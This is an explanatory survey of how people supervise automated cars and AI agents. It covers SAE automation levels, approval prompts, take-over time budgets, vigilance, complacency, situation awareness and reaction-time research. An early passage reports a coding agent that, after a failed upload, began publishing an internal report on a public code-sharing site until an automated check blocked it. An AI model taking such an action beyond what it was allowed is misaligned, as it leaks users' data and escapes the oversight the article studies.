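# Human supervision of automated driving and AI agents: monitoring, warnings and taking back control

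## What it means to supervise an automated system

A person supervises an automated system by watching it carry out a task and stepping in when it goes wrong. Airline pilots have worked this way with autopilots for decades. Drivers now do the same in cars that steer and control their own speed, as do people who use AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks on a computer.

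A driver on a motorway switches on BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, and takes both hands off the wheel. The system allows this, but the driver must keep watching the road (TimesLIVE, *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028*, 2026). The car holds its lane and its distance from the lorry ahead. After forty uneventful minutes, the lorry changes lane, revealing a stationary van with its hazard lights on. The car may brake. If it does not, the driver has to see the van, realise that the car is not slowing down, and brake.

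A developer asks Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to write a report and upload it to an internal drive. The upload fails, and the agent starts to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a very similar incident inside the company, which an automated check blocked. Without that check, the developer would have had to notice the command among the lines of text scrolling up the screen, realize that the site was public, and stop the command.

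The driver and the developer have the same job, which is to watch, notice when something changes, work out what it means, and act. Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed. For example, the developer may see the line but mistake the public site for an internal one. Both are *supervisors*, people who watch an automated system and have a duty to step in when it fails. A *take-over* is the change from automated to human control, whether the system prompts it or the person decides on it. How well it goes depends largely on whether there is a clear sign of the failure and whether the supervisor still has time to act after noticing it. Attention also fades over a long, uneventful watch, and people check a machine less once they trust it.

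### The levels of driving automation

Engineers describe automated cars with a scale from SAE International, an association that publishes technical standards for vehicles. The scale's reference document, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides driving into steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. Each level of the scale assigns these tasks to the person or the system.

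| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who steps in when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | The person in the driver's seat, on request |
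| 4, high automation | System, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The driver with BlueCruise is using *partial automation*, or Level 2. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. SAE International (2022) tells drivers in a one-page chart, "You must constantly supervise these support features". This is necessary because a Level 2 system recognises only some objects and events, and it cannot warn the driver about those it does not recognise.

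In *conditional automation*, or Level 3, the car monitors the road. The driver may look away and read or type, but must take over when asked. SAE International calls this being "receptive" and distinguishes it from monitoring, since a person can hear a telephone ring without having been monitoring the telephone. The system must detect when it is reaching its limits. For example, a motorway system that relies on visible lane markings may use its map and the car in front to cross a short stretch where the markings have faded. If the markings stay hidden for longer, it issues a *take-over request*, a signal to resume control, and keeps driving for at least several seconds. If nobody responds, the car may stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lights.

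Even at Level 3, the person must respond to obvious vehicle faults without a request to take over, such as when a tyre bursts and pulls the car to the left. They are not expected to respond if the glass falls out of a mirror unnoticed.

A level describes the role that the manufacturer designed for the person, but people do not always perform that role. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the one who must respond. Levels also belong to features, so one car may offer Level 2 on the open motorway and Level 3 in a traffic jam, and the driver's duty changes with the feature in use. SAE International rejects fractional levels because they make it unclear who does what. The industry still uses "Level 2+" for its more capable systems, including hands-free ones, but the driver's duties are the same as at Level 2.

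Most people will be using Level 2 systems for some time. Almost all assisted-driving systems on the market, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving, are Level 2, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026). In *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), S&P Global reported that BMW was withdrawing its Level 3 system from the 7 Series, and S&P expected Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. Manufacturers are liable while a Level 3 system drives, and these systems were expensive and worked only on certain roads in good weather. United Nations rules for advanced Level 2 systems leave responsibility with the driver and require constant driver monitoring, usually by a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

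Other companies are still working toward Level 3. Ford plans to offer it in 2028. General Motors intends to start the same year with the Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei, China, and aims for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

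At Level 4 the person in the car becomes a passenger, with no duty to watch or respond, because the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. People can still help remotely. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to drive over it. The assistant gives advice, but the system does the driving. Remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time, is a separate job.

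### AI agents and three ways of supervising them

An *AI agent* is a language-model system that pursues a goal by using software tools over many steps. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. Tools distinguish an agent from a chatbot, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents by them.

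One way to supervise an agent is to approve each action before it runs. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows a *permission prompt*, a dialogue where the user can approve that one action. Driving has few equivalents. The closest in SAE International's examples is a Level 2 parking feature that moves the car only while its owner, standing outside, holds down a button on the key. If a dog runs into the path, the owner lets go and the car stops. The owner can see the dog, whereas a developer facing a prompt has to predict what a line of code will do.

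A supervisor can also let the agent work, watch what it does, and interrupt when something looks wrong. This is the closest equivalent to Level 2 driving, because the system acts without asking and the person must catch its errors. After an interruption, though, an agent can usually pause mid-task for as long as the supervisor needs to read and think. Stopping a car in the fast lane is dangerous, so the driver must take over while it is moving and work out the situation while driving.

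The remaining way to supervise is to review finished work. Anthropic describes teams at the self-driving company Nuro that leave research agents running overnight and have "pull requests", or proposed sets of code changes, to review by morning. The driving counterpart would be a Level 4 car that parks itself while its owner shops. That car is designed to handle its own failures, but the reviewer has no such assurance about the agent. The reviewer can, however, reject a proposed change before anyone uses it, whereas inspecting a parked car can't undo a collision on the way. The reviewer loses this advantage when the agent does something that takes effect before the review, such as emailing a customer.

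Products mix these approaches. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a setting that lets it work freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and requires approval when it needs to go beyond it. This resembles Level 3, except that the agent can wait at the boundary, while a car is still moving at speed when it reaches its own. Claude Code now normally starts in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

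Mistakes can also be harder to recognise in an agent's work than in driving. A driver who sees the car drifting towards a barrier knows at once that it is dangerous, but an agent's harmful action may look exactly like its routine ones. For example, the same command can send code to a private shared store, which is ordinary work, or to a public one, which leaks the code. The damage may also be impossible to undo. Claude Code keeps snapshots so that users can reverse an agent's edits, but Anthropic warns that these do not cover files changed by shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

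Most actions are less serious than that. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions agents took through its public programming interface, and estimated that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions would take about four that nobody could reverse, and the screen might not distinguish them from the rest.

### Announced take-overs, silent failures and the time available

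In an announced take-over, the system detects that it cannot continue and alerts the supervisor. In a *silent failure*, the system makes an error without alerting the supervisor, who must notice it unaided. The car fails silently if it neither brakes for the stationary van nor warns the driver. An AI agent fails silently if it runs a harmful command that has passed an automated check, or runs one in a mode without prompts.

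Two intervals help show whether a supervisor can take back control in time. *Take-over time* runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the person's first deliberate control action. The *time budget* runs from the request, or from the first visible sign of trouble, to the point where harm can no longer be avoided. SAE International sets no figure for either, and asks only that a Level 3 request leave enough time for an appropriate response.

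Suppose the car on the motorway is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when the van comes into view 210 metres ahead, and the next lane is full, so only braking will help.

| Time | Event | Distance to the van |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The van comes into view | 210 m |
| 1.5 s | The driver notices it | 165 m |
| 3 s | The driver presses the brake | 120 m |
| 5 s | Last moment to brake, if nobody has yet done so | 60 m |
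| 7 s | Collision, if nobody brakes at all | 0 m |

With hard braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs v²/2a = 900/15 = 60 metres to stop. It can travel another 150 metres before braking, which takes five seconds at this speed. This is the time budget, and it is two seconds shorter than the time to the collision. This driver's take-over time is three seconds, so the car stops 60 metres short of the van. A driver who first brakes at six seconds hits the van at about 76 km/h.

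In a silent failure, the time available to respond starts when the van becomes visible, whether or not the driver is looking. A driver glancing at a phone can use up all of that time before starting to respond. A take-over request means the driver doesn't have to notice the problem unaided, but someone who has been reading must still find out what is happening on the road. A short take-over time also does not prove that the take-over was good, because the measurement ends at the first deliberate action, which may be a swerve into the next lane.

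For AI agents, the time budget for stepping in depends mainly on whether the program waits for approval. If it shows a permission prompt, the budget is open-ended because nothing happens until the user answers. Without a prompt, a single command may finish before anyone has read it, so the budget is close to zero. If the agent makes a long series of small errors, the supervisor has more time and can stop it partway through.

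### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these problems with several methods, each with its own weakness. In the laboratory, they can precisely time how quickly people see, feel and react, but only on tasks much simpler than driving. In driving simulators, they can stage the same emergency for every participant, but people who know they cannot be hurt may watch less carefully or brake differently. Studies on real roads record ordinary behaviour, but so few crashes occur that researchers have to rely on indirect measures such as where drivers look. Crash investigators can reconstruct a single failure second by second. Their reports cannot be used to calculate how often drivers fail, because nobody investigates the trips on which the driver stepped in successfully.

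Experiments on agents, like those in driving simulators, don't expose people to the real consequences of their mistakes. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers worked in a purpose-built environment, where a bad approval could not harm their own projects. Usage records come from real work, but companies see only part of that work and choose what to collect and publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its data cover only its own models and that it cannot tell real actions from tests. An agent may also appear unsupervised when a person checks its output later in a customer's own system, which Anthropic cannot see.

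## Theories of why people monitor automation poorly

Psychologists developed the main explanations for poor monitoring by studying control rooms, radar stations and cockpits, long before anyone supervised an automated car or an AI agent.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. She wrote about industrial plants, where operators watch a process from a control room and take over when something goes wrong. A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate, which are often the difficult ones, and they lose the routine work that kept them in practice.

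Operators who only monitor a process lose their skill at the controls first. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. After a long period of only watching, an expert may handle the controls like a beginner, and will find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own corrections. Operators also usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

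Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the result. In 1983 former manual operators were monitoring many of the automated plants, and Bainbridge warned that the next generation would not have that experience. Even an expert needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, which nobody can do before an emergency.

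If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and more accurately than people, a person cannot check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and automatic control can keep them looking acceptable long after a fault begins. For example, a controller may compensate for a slow leak by opening a supply valve a little further each hour, which keeps the level in the tank normal until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

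Bainbridge's remedies depend on the time available. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, operators can rehearse a few actions until they can do them without thinking, which gives them time to work out the rest. They can keep up their skills by running the process by hand for part of each shift, or on a simulator. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most reliable systems may require the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

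This argument rests on examples, and the loss of skill is hard to test because it may take years. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested much shorter periods in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and managed fuel, all on one screen. For 18 of the 24, a computer took over one of these tasks for ten minutes and then handed it back. After four rounds, the researchers found no significant loss of performance when participants returned to manual control. With only six people for each automated task, they could have missed a small loss, and the result is weak evidence about an operator who has not touched the controls for a year.

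Later writers have applied the argument well outside industrial plants. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog essay, applies them to office workers who monitor AI agents. For instance, a programmer who only reviews an agent's code gets less practice at writing code, which is the kind of work that makes a good reviewer.

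### The vigilance decrement

Bainbridge also claimed that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She based this on experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, when radar operators were missing signals.

In Mackworth's clock test (1948), a pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one each second. It jumped two steps at once only 12 times in each half-hour, and participants had to report each double jump. The session lasted two hours. Detection fell by about 10 percentage points after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. People also took longer to respond. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the *vigilance decrement*.

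Bainbridge called such monitoring "humanly impossible", which is a stronger claim than this result supports, because Mackworth's participants still caught most of the double jumps at the end of the watch. But they knew that signals would keep coming, at about 24 an hour. A driver may go months without seeing the car make a dangerous error, and a person watching an AI agent through a long session may not know what an error would look like.

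Psychologists disagree about the cause. One explanation is that watching for a rare signal takes continuous effort and uses up attention faster than the person can restore it. People do tend to rate these tasks as tiring, even though they look easy. The other is that the task is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. Mackworth found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch temporarily restored performance. This fits the second explanation better, because a call gives the person something new to attend to but no rest. Breaks and shorter watches also helped, which fits both explanations, because a break provides rest and relieves boredom.

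The right remedy depends on why people monitor poorly. A tired supervisor needs a shorter watch, but a bored one may do better with more to do. A common suggestion is to add artificial faults so that supervisors have more to detect. Bainbridge objected that if the computer appeared to fail more often, operators would stop trusting it. They might then increase their workload by doing the work themselves as well as checking the computer.

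### Automation complacency

Fully alert supervisors can also miss a failure because they are attending to something else. *Automation complacency* means that people check a system less than its real failure rate warrants, because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. They tested 40 people in two experiments, using the same kind of flight simulation as the 1992 study.

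The 1992 report describes one such experiment, in which 24 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the computer monitored the gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in each ten-minute block. Normally the computer turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key. Participants knew that these silent failures could happen.

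For half the participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for some of them and 9 (56.25%) for others. For the other half, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Over the first ten blocks, participants in both halves had to catch an average of 45 malfunctions themselves, so they had the same amount of practice on average.

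The people whose computer changed in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of its misses, while detection stayed low among those whose computer had constant reliability. The difference was significant from the second block onward. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the computer's monitoring off completely. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the constant rate was high or low. People watched a computer that missed seven of the 16 malfunctions in every block no better than one that missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter, because people form an early view of how a device behaves and stop questioning it unless the behaviour changes. The experiment's design may have helped to preserve that view, because a missed malfunction corrected itself after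 ten seconds, and someone looking at the fuel display during that time would never have known about it.

The effect also depended on people having other tasks to do. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the gauges to watch, the participants detected failures very well, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that people in the main experiment missed failures because their attention was divided, not because they couldn't see them. The researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so some of the apparent complacency may have been people following instructions, although both groups received the same ones.

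### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

People can monitor automation poorly even when they look at the right display. The engineer Mica Endsley describes *situation awareness* as perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. A driver may see brake lights ahead (perception), realise that the traffic is stopping (understanding) and expect the car behind to get too close (anticipation).

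The crew of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 may have misunderstood which mode the autopilot was in. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, suggest that the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they knew what they had typed, and the failure was one of understanding rather than perception.

Automation can weaken a person's understanding because they no longer have to work things out before acting. Researchers call this being *out of the loop*. When the automation fails, the person needs extra time to find out what has happened before they can decide what to do. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes decisions by following rules. Participants had different amounts of control over the decisions. Then the expert system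 failed, and they had to continue without it.

People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. People who kept some control over the decisions lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the change from active to passive processing, meaning that people understood less when they followed the system's decisions than when they made their own. If so, complacency is not the whole problem, and making supervisors look at the screen more often would not fully solve it. For example, a developer can read every line an agent writes and still not know why the agent took that approach.

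### Signal detection theory

A supervisor who notices something odd still has to decide whether to call it a fault. Signal detection theory models this decision as comparing the strength of the evidence with a threshold. Faults usually produce stronger evidence than normal operation, but the ranges overlap, so a higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults.

The theory separates two things that a simple count of missed faults mixes together. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the person can tell a fault from normal operation. It is the distance between the average evidence for each, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between those averages, so it measures how willing the person is to say "fault". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding whether to act, gives the standard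 formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of faults the person reports, and FA is the share of normal cases they wrongly report as faults. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations.

Suppose the evidence averages 0 in normal operation and 2 during a fault, with a standard deviation of 1, so sensitivity is 2. A neutral supervisor sets the threshold halfway, at 1. Another supervisor has learned that faults are rare and sets it at 2.5, which shifts the criterion by 1.5. The table shows the results if each makes 1,000 checks, of which 10 involve a real fault.

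| | Neutral criterion (c = 0) | Shifted criterion (c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 84% | 31% |
| Normal cases reported as faults | 16% | 0.6% |
| Faults caught, out of 10 | About 8 | About 3 |
| False alarms, out of 990 | About 157 | About 6 |

Both supervisors are equally good at telling faults from normal operation. The second demands stronger evidence before reporting a fault, and so misses most of them.

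That may be a sensible choice. If p is the proportion of checks that involve a fault, the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is:

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

With one fault in every 100 checks, the shifted criterion is about right if missing a fault is five times as bad as a false alarm, and the neutral criterion is right if missing one is 99 times as bad. Needlessly touching the brake does little harm compared with hitting a stationary van, so a driver should accept many false alarms. A developer who must stop and investigate 157 harmless commands to catch eight bad ones will probably start approving commands without much thought.

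The distinction also helps in choosing a remedy. If detection falls during a watch because sensitivity has dropped, a rest or a clearer display may help. If the person has become reluctant to report faults, reducing the penalty for false alarms or telling them how often faults occur may help more.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the theory to people who check AI decisions for unfairness as well as inaccuracy. Reviewers can judge accuracy by comparing an output with the facts, but to judge fairness they also need a standard. If one reviewer wants equal approval rates for two groups of loan applicants and another wants equal error rates, they can disagree about which decisions are faults even if both are attentive. The organisation therefore has to choose a standard before it can measure anyone's sensitivity. The paper also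 describes how the task, the system and the person can each affect sensitivity and the tendency to report errors. It provides a framework for experiments and does not measure how well reviewers perform.

How an AI system presents its help may shift people's decision criterion even if overall accuracy stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares systems that recommend an answer with "hypothesis-driven" systems, which help people assess the evidence themselves. People given hypothesis-driven help kept a criterion similar to the one they used without AI. Measuring accuracy alone would miss such a difference, because two forensic analysts can make the same number of mistakes while one mostly accuses innocent people and the other mostly overlooks guilty ones.

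In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person who is less accurate than the AI gets better results by accepting its advice more readily. The same habit can do harm when the person is more accurate, and someone about as accurate as the AI does best with no leaning either way. The model scores accuracy, however, so it does not justify approving an agent's actions by default when a few of the errors would cause serious harm.

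### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If automation weakens skill, attention and understanding, then more automation should make people worse at recovering from its failures. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, which fall harder the taller they are. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a system does more of a task or takes over later stages of it. For example, a medical system that chooses a treatment is more automated than one that only suggests a diagnosis.

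The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the degrees from lowest to highest and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking of people's results. A correlation of +1 means results always improved with more automation, and −1 means they always got worse.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
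|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The results support the predicted trade-off, but experiments varied widely, and several found no effect on recovery. The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In those six, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This suggests that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing actions. But the researchers looked for a boundary between these two kinds of automation only after seeing the main results, and few of the experiments measured recovery.

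Most participants were students doing simplified tasks, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that findings from simple systems may not carry over to complex ones, which can behave in ways that nobody predicted. They then tested this in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), where licensed crews carried out procedures in a full nuclear control-room simulator with varying degrees of computer help. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how crews handled a failure.

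Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the computer helping the crews kept working, so more help from it could be expected to make the failure easier to manage. With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked operators which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

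Jamieson and Skraaning defended their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They later widened the argument in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation incidents to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. They have a point, since supervisors must also deal with cases where the software works as designed but the design does not suit the circumstances. For example, a driver has to brake when a driver-assistance system ignores an unfamiliar obstacle, even though the system has not broken down.

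The small number of crews is a harder objection to answer, because an experiment with eight crews can show that a large effect is unlikely but cannot rule out a moderate one. All the scenarios also involved a valve fault, so after the first one the crews may have been looking for another. The nuclear study is therefore a good reason to doubt that the student experiments apply directly to expert teams, but it is weak evidence that experts are immune. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question is open for complex work.

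If the trade-off holds, better displays might reduce it. In slides for NASA, Wickens proposed making automation more transparent, so that people can follow what it is doing and keep their situation awareness without giving up the benefits of automation. The 2014 meta-analysis tested whether displays had such an effect and did not find one, but it included too few experiments to rule it out.

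## Laboratory measurements of how fast people see, feel and react

Even a supervisor who is watching closely needs time to respond. Psychologists have measured how quickly people can respond since the nineteenth century, usually by asking them to press a key as soon as they see a light, hear a tone or feel a touch. These times are a lower limit on take-over times, because a real failure is harder to recognise than a light coming on.

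### The stages of a response

To respond to a signal, a person has to sense it, recognise what it is, choose what to do and move. When the car in front brakes, for example, the driver behind sees brighter red lights, recognises them as brake lights, decides to brake rather than steer, and moves a foot to the pedal. Visual Expert, the website of the psychologist Marc Green, also includes the time the machine takes to respond, since a car does not stop as soon as the pedal is pressed. An emergency tends to speed up large movements and impair fine ones, which is less of a problem for a driver stamping on a brake than for a developer who has to type an exact command.

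The simplest reaction-time experiments use one signal and one response, so participants have almost nothing to recognise or choose. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, quotes a review that gives average reaction times of 140–160 milliseconds for sound, 155 for touch and 180–200 for light. People react faster to sound than to light partly because a sound signal reaches the brain in 8–10 milliseconds, while a visual signal takes 20–40.

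BioNumbers' *Reaction time* gives an average of 220 milliseconds for simple reactions and 384 milliseconds when people must first recognise the signal. The movement takes equally long in both cases, so mental processing accounts for the extra time.

Newer experiments have measured longer response times and differ on which sense is fastest. *Optimizing electrotactile stimulation intensity for responses under cognitive load* (2026) compared a light with a weak electrical pulse on the skin. *Vibrotactile Alerting to Prevent Accidents in Highway Construction Work Zones* (2023) tested possible warnings for road workers on 17 people.

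| Average reaction time, in milliseconds | Light | Sound | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older studies, from BioNumbers | 180–200 | 140–160 | 155 |
| *Optimizing electrotactile stimulation intensity for responses under cognitive load* (medians) | 360 | Not compared | 329 |
| *Vibrotactile Alerting to Prevent Accidents in Highway Construction Work Zones* (means) | 443 | 597 | 337 |

People also responded most slowly to sound in *Delivering tactile stimuli via mobile browsers* (2026), but they responded fastest to it in the driver-workload tests that *Detection-Response Task* summarises. In the road-work experiment, the standard deviation of response times to sound was 639 milliseconds, more than the average. A few very slow responses probably pulled that average up.

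Equipment explains some of the disagreement between studies. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, note that Francis Galton recorded reactions to light below 190 milliseconds in young people in the nineteenth century, while recent large studies report longer times that differ markedly between laboratories. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* reports a delay of 18 milliseconds from a fast monitor and a gaming mouse. Other equipment can add 40 milliseconds or more, which is larger than the gap between light and touch in the electrical-pulse experiment.

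A car at 30 metres per second travels only 1.2 metres in 40 milliseconds, so these differences matter much less than whether the person notices the signal at all. Using two senses at once seems to help. In the mobile-browser experiment, people responded faster to any pair of signals than to any single one, but adding a third did not make them any faster.

### How the skin senses vibration

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the number of touch-sensitive nerve units in the hairless skin of one hand at about 17,000. Two kinds of receptor do most of the vibration sensing. Meissner corpuscles lie near the surface and respond best to a slow flutter of roughly 10 to 50 hertz (vibrations per second). Pacinian corpuscles lie deeper and respond best at around 200 to 300 hertz. At those frequencies, a fingertip can detect movements smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre.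 But each Pacinian corpuscle responds to vibration over a wide area of skin, so people are worse at locating these vibrations than at detecting them.

People can distinguish two touches about 1 millimetre apart on the fingertips, but on the back the touches must be several centimetres apart, according to *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025). A driver is therefore unlikely to know which of two vibration motors is running if they are a centimetre apart in the seat back. These figures are only a rough guide to vibrating seats because vibration, unlike a light touch, spreads through the skin and the padding.

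Clothing absorbs some of a warning's vibration before it reaches the skin. Vibration from the road or engine can also hide the warning, an effect psychologists call masking. Masking is strongest when both vibrations excite the same kind of receptor, so a buzz near 250 hertz hides a 250-hertz warning pulse more than a slow rumble from the road does.

When several points on the body vibrate together, people also often fail to notice that one of them has moved, especially if another burst of vibration comes between the old pattern and the new one. A driver may therefore feel the seat vibrating without noticing that the warning has moved from the left side to the right.

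### Choosing between responses

Response times also rise with the number of possible signals. In 1885 the German researcher Merkel asked people to rest their fingers on ten keys. An Arabic numeral from 1 to 5 stood for a finger of the right hand and a Roman numeral from I to V for a finger of the left, and people had to lift the matching finger. As *Information Theory and Cognition* describes, Hick later used these data and his own to derive what psychologists now call Hick's law:

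response time = a × log₂(M + 1)

M is the number of equally likely signals, and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. Hick added 1 because the person also has to allow for the possibility of no signal. The logarithm measures information in bits, where one bit is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people process about 5 bits per second in choice-reaction experiments, or one bit every 0.2 seconds. At that rate, Hick's formula gives reaction times of 0.2 seconds for one possible signal, 0.4 for three and 0.6 for seven.

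Practice weakens the effect. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites studies in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many choices they had. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, van 't Wout (2017) identified another reason for the slowing, which is that each signal comes up less often and less recently when there are more signals. Holding frequency and recency constant for some signals removed about two-thirds of the effect for them.

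This is a problem for supervisors, who seldom practise the responses they need in an emergency. Participants in these experiments also know in advance which response belongs to each signal. A driver whose car starts to drift has to decide whether to steer, brake or do both, and a developer may never have seen the error on the screen before.

### Braking for expected and unexpected events

Braking takes longer than pressing a key, and expectation makes a large difference. Green reviewed the published measurements in 2000 and arrived at three typical times, which Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, summarise:

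| Event | Typical time until the driver brakes |
|---|---|
| Fully expected | 0.70–0.75 s |
| Unexpected but common, such as brake lights ahead | 1.25 s |
| Surprising, such as something moving into the car's path | 1.5 s |

The psychologist Heikki Summala objected that such figures ignore urgency. He argued that in sufficiently urgent situations, drivers brake within a second even when the event is highly unexpected. If so, some of the 1.5 seconds may pass because drivers do not yet see a need to brake hard, and the figure is not a fixed limit of the human body.

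### Seeing that the gap is closing

A driver approaching a stopped car sees its image grow. If the car is W metres wide and D metres away, its image covers an angle of about W/D radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). As the driver approaches at v metres per second, the angle grows at this rate:

rate of growth = Wv/D²

Because the distance is squared, the image grows very slowly at first and then very fast. Halving the distance makes the image grow four times as fast.

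Hoffmann and Mortimer (1996), in *Scaling of Relative Velocity Between Vehicles*, asked four groups of people to judge the relative speed of a vehicle ahead. They could do so only when the vehicle's image was growing faster than about 0.003 radians per second. The measured threshold depended heavily on how well people understood the task, which required them to express one speed as a ratio of another. Engineering students found this easier than the general public did, and their judgements were closer to the true values.

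Suppose a car travels at 75 mph (33.5 metres per second) towards a stopped car 1.75 metres wide. The image grows at 0.003 radians per second when the distance is:

D = √(Wv/0.003) = √(1.75 × 33.5/0.003) ≈ 140 metres

At this point the collision is 4.2 seconds away. Stopping at full braking of 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) takes v²/2g ≈ 57 metres, which leaves the driver 83 metres, or about 2.5 seconds, to recognise the danger and press the brake. With the weaker braking of 7.5 metres per second squared assumed in the earlier motorway example, the driver has only 1.9 seconds. At half the speed, with braking at 1 g, the driver would have about 5 seconds.

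These figures assume that the driver acts on the first growth people can judge. *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction “Thresholds” of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity* (Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer, 2014) reports that researchers who reconstruct crashes have suggested a threshold about ten times higher. By the time the growth reaches 0.03 radians per second, the stopped car is only 44 metres away, and even instant full braking could not prevent a collision. Mortimer and colleagues recommend keeping the lower value as the true threshold for perception. The two values may describe different things, since a driver can see that a gap is closing before deciding that it requires an emergency stop.

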